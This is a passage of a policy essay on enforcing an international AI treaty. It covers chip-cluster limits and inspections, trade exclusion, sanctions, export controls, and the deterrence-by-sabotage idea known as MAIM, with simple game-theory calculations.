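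It also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do in two years what takes 144 chips today. If the trend continued, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually search ordinary people's computers. Gan's model leaves out this problem because it assumes that capabilities stop advancing during a pause unless someone cheats.

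To make the limits enforceable, members would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center, and the treaty's governing council could cap annual production so that no country stockpiled chips for a sudden attempt to exceed the limits.

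Under the draft, non-members could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and could face sanctions or, as a last resort, attack. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and give up or disable its large groups of chips. In Barrett's terms, the draft makes joining more attractive by reserving the use of powerful AI hardware for members.

At first, the governing council would consist of the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Both would also have to approve *challenge inspections*, in which inspectors visit a suspected secret site within 24 hours. Either country could block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention. A veto would look suspicious, and the draft allows a member to act alone on credible evidence of a breach. But as Iraq showed,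 a government may refuse inspectors because it is hiding something other than a breach.

### What inspectors could find

Size largely determines whether a foreign government could find a hidden data center. Scher and colleagues' estimates date from 2025, and their training times assume the chips run at half their maximum speed.

| H100 chips in one place | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations | How hard they are to find |
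|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly very hard |
| 16 | 2 years | Very hard |

The largest sites need so much electricity that satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. But other industrial sites, such as aluminum smelters, use similar amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit them to check that nobody had converted one into a data center. At 700 watts each, 1,000 H100s need less than a megawatt before cooling, which is too little to detect them by their power use.

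For smaller sites, verifiers would rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, and the draft offers whistleblowers asylum. Sales records miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A government could spread 100,000 chips over 100 sites of 1,000 each. Training one model across many distant sites is difficult, though, and the draft bans research that would make it easier.

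Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, so the short training times in the table don't mean that a violator could build superintelligence that quickly. But the largest data centers could cross the limit before an inspector arrived, which is why the draft calls for continuous monitoring at declared sites.

At those sites, inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. With 2025 methods, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables, which would prevent large-scale training without revealing what customers asked the model. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, the cables would protect many of the owner's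 secrets.

Chips that could report their own location and use would make inspections less intrusive. Current chips have security flaws that a determined government could exploit, and Scher and colleagues expected reliable versions to take two to five more years. Until then, they want inspectors on site or the chips switched off. They also allow less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities such as military data centers. This makes the treaty easier to accept but leaves the weakest checks where a government would most want to hide a program.

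Research is even harder to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI without attracting attention.

Existing models pose a similar problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence research much by themselves. According to Amodei, AI had begun to speed up its own development by September 2026. A data center permitted to run an existing model could now use it for banned research, and slow cables would not prevent that. Inspectors would have to see what the model was working on, and governments have usually refused that kind of access.

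## What can bind a state that refuses to join?

A state that refuses to sign an AI treaty doesn't have to let inspectors in. If it keeps racing, the members that hold back lose ground to it, and some of them may leave.

In Barrett's example with three or more countries, a country that refuses ends up 4 points better off than if it held back, as long as the others don't change what they do. To change its choice, the others must either penalize refusal by more than 4 points or take away the country's means of racing.

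The treaty's members could threaten to race too, but that would bring back the danger they joined the treaty to avoid. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) calls this an internal penalty because it uses only the moves of the original game. An external penalty comes from another part of the relationship, such as a tariff on the exports of a country that keeps killing whales. External penalties are more credible because members can impose them without joining the race.

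### Shutting non-members out

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, contains the treaty's trade rules. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they also had to ban exports to them. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, stop importing those products from non-members, and discourage the export of technology for making the chemicals.

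Such rules hurt an outsider more as the treaty grows. Suppose an outsider loses 1 point from exclusion for each member. A country that gains 4 points by refusing stays out while there are three members and joins once there are five. Each new member increases the loss for countries still outside, so the first few are the hardest to recruit.

Every member of the United Nations has since joined, but the trade rules were not the only reason. Rich countries also helped poor ones pay for the change, and chemical companies had found substitutes. The rules were meant to increase membership and to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty, but the negotiators later disagreed about which aim was the main one, according to Brack, who studied the treaty's trade provisions.

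Members may trade normally with a non-member that obeys the limits and reports its data, so the penalty depends on what a country does. Under a similar rule for AI, a government that disliked a treaty drafted in Washington could avoid the penalty by complying without signing.

The treaty also told members to find out whether they could restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 they decided it wasn't feasible. An AI treaty would have the same problem, because a drug or a computer program carries no trace of the model that helped to design it. Members could refuse to sell chips to an outsider, but they would struggle to identify which of its products were made with a forbidden AI.

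Nordhaus applies the idea to climate change, where holding back costs more. If ten identical countries each act alone, each counts only its own tenth of the damage from its emissions, so the average price they put on carbon is a tenth of what would be best for all of them. In the model, treaties without penalties hardly help, because countries only form pairs and the price rises to just a fifth of the best level.

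In a climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus calculates that a fairly low tariff would get most countries to join if the agreed price is no more than $50 per ton. The club is a theoretical model, which he compares to physics in a vacuum.

The tariff needed to make a country join a treaty rises with what joining would cost that country. Suppose a country sells $500 billion of goods a year to the members and its exporters bear the whole cost of any tariff. A 3 percent tariff would cost it $15 billion a year, enough to make it accept a treaty that costs $10 billion a year. If the country thinks an AI pause would cost it $100 billion a year, the tariff has to be above 20 percent. Tariffs that high also hurt the members' own consumers and invite retaliation,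 so the threat becomes less believable as the treaty becomes more demanding.

### How often do sanctions work?

Governments also use economic sanctions to make a single country change its policy. The best-known count of the results is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* reports that they found 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or 35 percent. The rate was lower for sanctions imposed after 1973, at 24 percent. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demands and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

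In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40 successes. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and that in eight more the target had not made the concessions that Hufbauer and colleagues credited to it. Elliott replied that Pape was looking for cases in which sanctions had worked alone, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions helped. The original figure is therefore an estimate of how often sanctions contribute to success, and Pape's is an estimate of how often they can replace force.

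Neither figure is a good forecast for an AI treaty, partly because governments often impose sanctions for reasons other than changing the target's policy. Cato Unbound, an online magazine, gives the example of President Reagan's measures after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Officials had little hope of changing Soviet policy, though the measures may have satisfied an angry public.

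Game theorists have since raised a deeper problem. When a threat of sanctions works, no sanctions are imposed, so studies of imposed sanctions leave out that success. Suppose a group of countries threatens 100 governments with sanctions. Sixty give in at once, 40 refuse, and 14 of those 40 give in after sanctions begin. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 35 percent, although 74 of the 100 governments gave in. The rate is also low because the governments that refuse tend to be those with the most to gain from defiance or the least to lose from sanctions.

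This strengthens the case for sanctions against most countries, but not against one determined to race. A small state that wants to host a forbidden data center and depends on imported chips and foreign banks would probably give in to a threat of sanctions. A great power that expects AI to decide its future is more likely to be among the 40 that refuse. Sanctions also take time to hurt, and the race could end before they do.

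Narrow sanctions cost those who impose them less, but they seem to achieve less. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) reports a consensus among scholars that conventional trade and financial sanctions succeed about 40 percent of the time, and most targeted ones, such as bans on luxury goods, about 20 percent. It cites the financial sanctions on Iran over its nuclear program as a success. But the United States restored those sanctions when it left the nuclear deal, although Iran was complying, and a government that expects such treatment has little reason to comply.

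### Taking away the chips

Export controls work even on a government that won't change its mind, because they take away what it needs to race. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Washington has not offered to lift these controls if China slows down, so they are not a penalty for refusing an AI treaty.

The clearest sign of the controls' effect is a comparison of data centers. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The comparison covers only two sites, and nobody knows how much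 computing power China would have had without the controls. Still, we would expect such a shortage of good chips if the controls were working.

China has several ways around them, including its own chip industry. DeepSeek says that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). That is good evidence that the chips can run a finished model for customers, but weaker evidence that they can train a leading one.

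Smuggling is another way around the controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that it has probably supplied at least 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The US government has also repeatedly loosened the controls. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that it has allowed Nvidia to ship the H200, a more powerful chip, to China under certain conditions.

A Chinese company can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger American one, a practice called *distillation*. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese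 officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its own account, and no public evidence establishes how much distillation has helped.

Chip controls mainly slow a country's own research. In Gan's model of a pause, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so a country with 7 percent of its rival's computing power would do research about a quarter as fast. But in Gan's main example, the follower at first gets 81 percent of its progress from picking up the leader's methods. If controls slowed the research behind the other 19 percent to a quarter of its former speed, the follower's total progress would fall by only about 14 percent.

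The controls would achieve more if the leader paused, because the follower would have less and less to copy. In the simplified version of the model, a follower that gains four times as much from copying as from its own research closes a six-month lead in about 12 months. Slowing its own research to a quarter of that speed extends this to about 21 months. Denying chips to a rival could therefore give a country more time to slow down safely, which is one reason Amodei wants both the controls and a slower pace.

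In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to pass three bills, which Mowshowitz also supports. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are, which would make smuggling harder. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, so that a president could not loosen the controls alone. The MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, which would slow Huawei and its suppliers. Even perfect hardware controls would not stop distillation, which can take place over the internet.

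Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls began in 2022, but the controls have cost Nvidia sales and led Chinese companies that would have preferred its chips to buy from Huawei. The more chips China makes for itself, the less a future threat to cut off its supply can achieve.

### Threatening to break a rival's AI

If a state has the chips it needs and doesn't fear sanctions, others can still threaten to sabotage its AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a race would lead to such threats anyway. It predicts that a great power would sabotage any rival project that looked likely to produce superintelligence, because its own survival would be at stake whether the rival controlled the result or lost control of it. If every power knows this, the paper argues, none will try to build superintelligence. It calls this arrangement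 *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM.

An attacker could start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model while it trains. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, which deterred nuclear attacks because each superpower could strike back after being hit. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, an AI race lacks this safeguard because the winner dominates the loser in every field. The threatened attack therefore has to come before a rival wins. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and compare MAIM to the attacks on Iran's nuclear program rather than to mutual assured destruction.

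*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM would be more stable if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it. Critics doubt that either condition would be met. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty, set out seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025).

| What deterrence needs | MIRI's doubt | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
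|---|---|---|
| A red line that the rival must cross to get superintelligence | Ordinary AI work could turn into the dangerous kind with little warning | Most forecasts allow months or years between the two |
| A way to see when the rival crosses it | Even developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do | Security at most companies is lax, so spies can watch |
| A clear message about where it is | A rival can advance in steps too small to justify an attack | Vague threats can deter too, and talks can make them clearer |
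| The ability to carry out the threat | Sabotage delays a project but doesn't stop it | Data centers are hard to hide, and chip supply chains are fragile |
| The will to do so | Open attacks could lead to war | Attitudes will change as governments understand the danger |
| A cost larger than the prize | The prize may be world dominance | The threat is useful even if it only slows the rival |
| A rival that weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition could make leaders gamble | No state would race at all costs if it expected a strong response |

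The fourth and sixth conditions are closely linked. Suppose a state loses 2 points by attempting a superintelligence project and gains 10 if it succeeds. If the state expects sabotage to stop the project with probability *q*, its average payoff is 10(1 − *q*) − 2, so it abandons the project only if *q* is above 80 percent. Sabotage is unlikely to be that reliable if a developer can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

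If the attacker also does 10 points of damage to other targets whenever it stops the project, the state gives up once *q* is above 40 percent. The threat then works even if sabotage is much less reliable, but carrying it out means attacking more than the AI project, which raises the risk of war. MIRI thinks the proposal would probably have to rely on this kind of threat. In the AI race role-playing exercises Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept going at a slower pace.

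On the second condition, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of attack can make a rival accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't punish a rival for crossing a line until it can detect the crossing. The state could threaten other targets unless the rival opened its laboratories, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at thousands of AIs doing research without human help. That line was clearer in 2025 than it is now. Amodei says AI has begun to speed up its own development, and nobody can say exactly when assistance becomes autonomy. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a vague threat can still deter. No rival has taken down the American power grid, even though Washington has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response. But an attack on a power grid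 is a single, visible event, while AI research tools improve gradually.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who studies deterrence at RAND, doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He argues that neither can hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither will have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. Each would study the other's progress "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and be ready to strike on a misreading.

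MIRI proposes moving the red line back to things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. This would make violations easier to detect and sabotage more effective. Governments would also have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, so each would be threatening war to enforce a limit that it also had to accept. This arrangement is close to the draft treaty, which allows force as a last resort.

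### How a race could lead to war

Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is that most of these dangers exist even without MAIM. If governments would attack a rival's project anyway, it is better for them to discuss beforehand what would provoke them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026 by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, examines whether governments would attack.

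Rendall and colleagues see several routes to war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and choose to fight. One could also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground might automate the decision to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may also prefer to fight before that happens.

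They also give reasons for doubt. Most policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. A cyberattack might not stop a program, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power to prevent what looks like harmless research. But in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby. If an AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, a government might take a similar risk.

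A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows what AI could change. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*,

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage if it does retaliate, and *I* is the cost of attacking. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, the prize has to be worth more than 910 if *π* is 10 percent, and more than 102 if *π* is 50 percent. An AI that could find hidden submarines would raise *π* and so make a first strike more tempting.

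Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. An AI race makes Taiwan's chip factories more valuable and any crisis there more likely to turn into war. Chip controls may add to this risk, because China has less to lose from the destruction of those factories if it can't buy their best chips. Rendall and colleagues do not make this last argument, and the other consequences of a war would probably matter far more to Beijing.

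*Against racing to AGI* compares MAIM with an open race and reaches no conclusion about which is more likely to lead to nuclear war. It adds that deterrence could only work temporarily, because better training methods will eventually remove the need for large data centers, leaving none to threaten. MAIM also works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. A government that doesn't think superintelligence is possible won't expect an attack on its data centers, so the threat can't deter it.

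Mazarr goes further and questions whether any moment in AI development will justify an attack. If superintelligence arrives in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, no single advance will give either country control over the other. Mazarr therefore recommends that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI programs, gather better intelligence on each other and make their societies harder to damage. These measures would reduce the fear that drives a conditional cooperator to race, but they would not stop a state that wanted to race anyway. The proposal also assumes that progress will be gradual, which Hendrycks and Khoja dispute.

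### Turning a hesitant state into a racer

Coercion meant to restrain a state can also provoke it to race. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence, at least in public, and that talk of a race comes mostly from Americans, many of them in the technology industry. China could be hiding its intentions, but if it isn't, American pressure may convince it that it has to race.

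The first section's assurance game shows when this happens. A developer that gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if it rushes alone will be careful if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to be careful. Suppose China's estimate is 60 percent, so it is careful. The United States then threatens a penalty for rushing, which China sees as hostile, and China's estimate falls to 40 percent. Care is now worth 1.2 to China, and rushing is worth 1.4 minus the penalty. A penalty of 0.3 would keep China careful despite the lost trust. With a penalty of 0.1, China would rush, although it would have been careful without the threat.

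The current chip controls apply to China whether or not it shows restraint, so they reduce trust without making restraint more attractive. They may still be worth having if China would race anyway, because they slow it down. If China would hold back, the United States could offer to relax them in return for verified restraint, as members of the Montreal Protocol relax trade restrictions on non-members that comply with its terms. China would have to expect the next president to honor the offer.

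### What if the strongest state refuses?

Most proposals assume that the United States will coerce states that refuse to join a treaty. But the United States could itself refuse a treaty that everyone else wanted, and then others would have to coerce it. It has the leading AI companies and the most computing power, and in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

Other countries would have some hold over the United States if it refused to join. The machines that make the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, and factories in Taiwan turn out most of the chips themselves. Together the two could slow American AI more than any tariff could. But both depend on the United States for their defense, so their threat to cut it off would be hard to believe. China has less to lose. In October 2025 it announced strict new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers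 need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the two governments made a deal in which China suspended those limits for a year and Washington suspended a recent expansion of its own export controls. A rival can therefore win concessions from the leading power by withholding something it needs, but persuading that power to give up its lead would be much harder.

The remaining threat is sabotage. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates the chance that China could use it to restrain the United States. Three things would have to happen:

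| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 percent. They are one analyst's judgments, and changing each by ten percentage points could put the result between 15 and 39 percent. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia has little hope of catching up in AI.

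A country that wanted such threats to restrain everyone, itself included, would have to leave its own data centers open to attack. According to Delaney, this would involve measures such as building them far from cities and not giving them the strongest protection against hackers. That would also let thieves steal the models. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States do the opposite and make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Rivals would then have less reason to strike first in a crisis, but they would also have less power to stop an American government that had decided to race.
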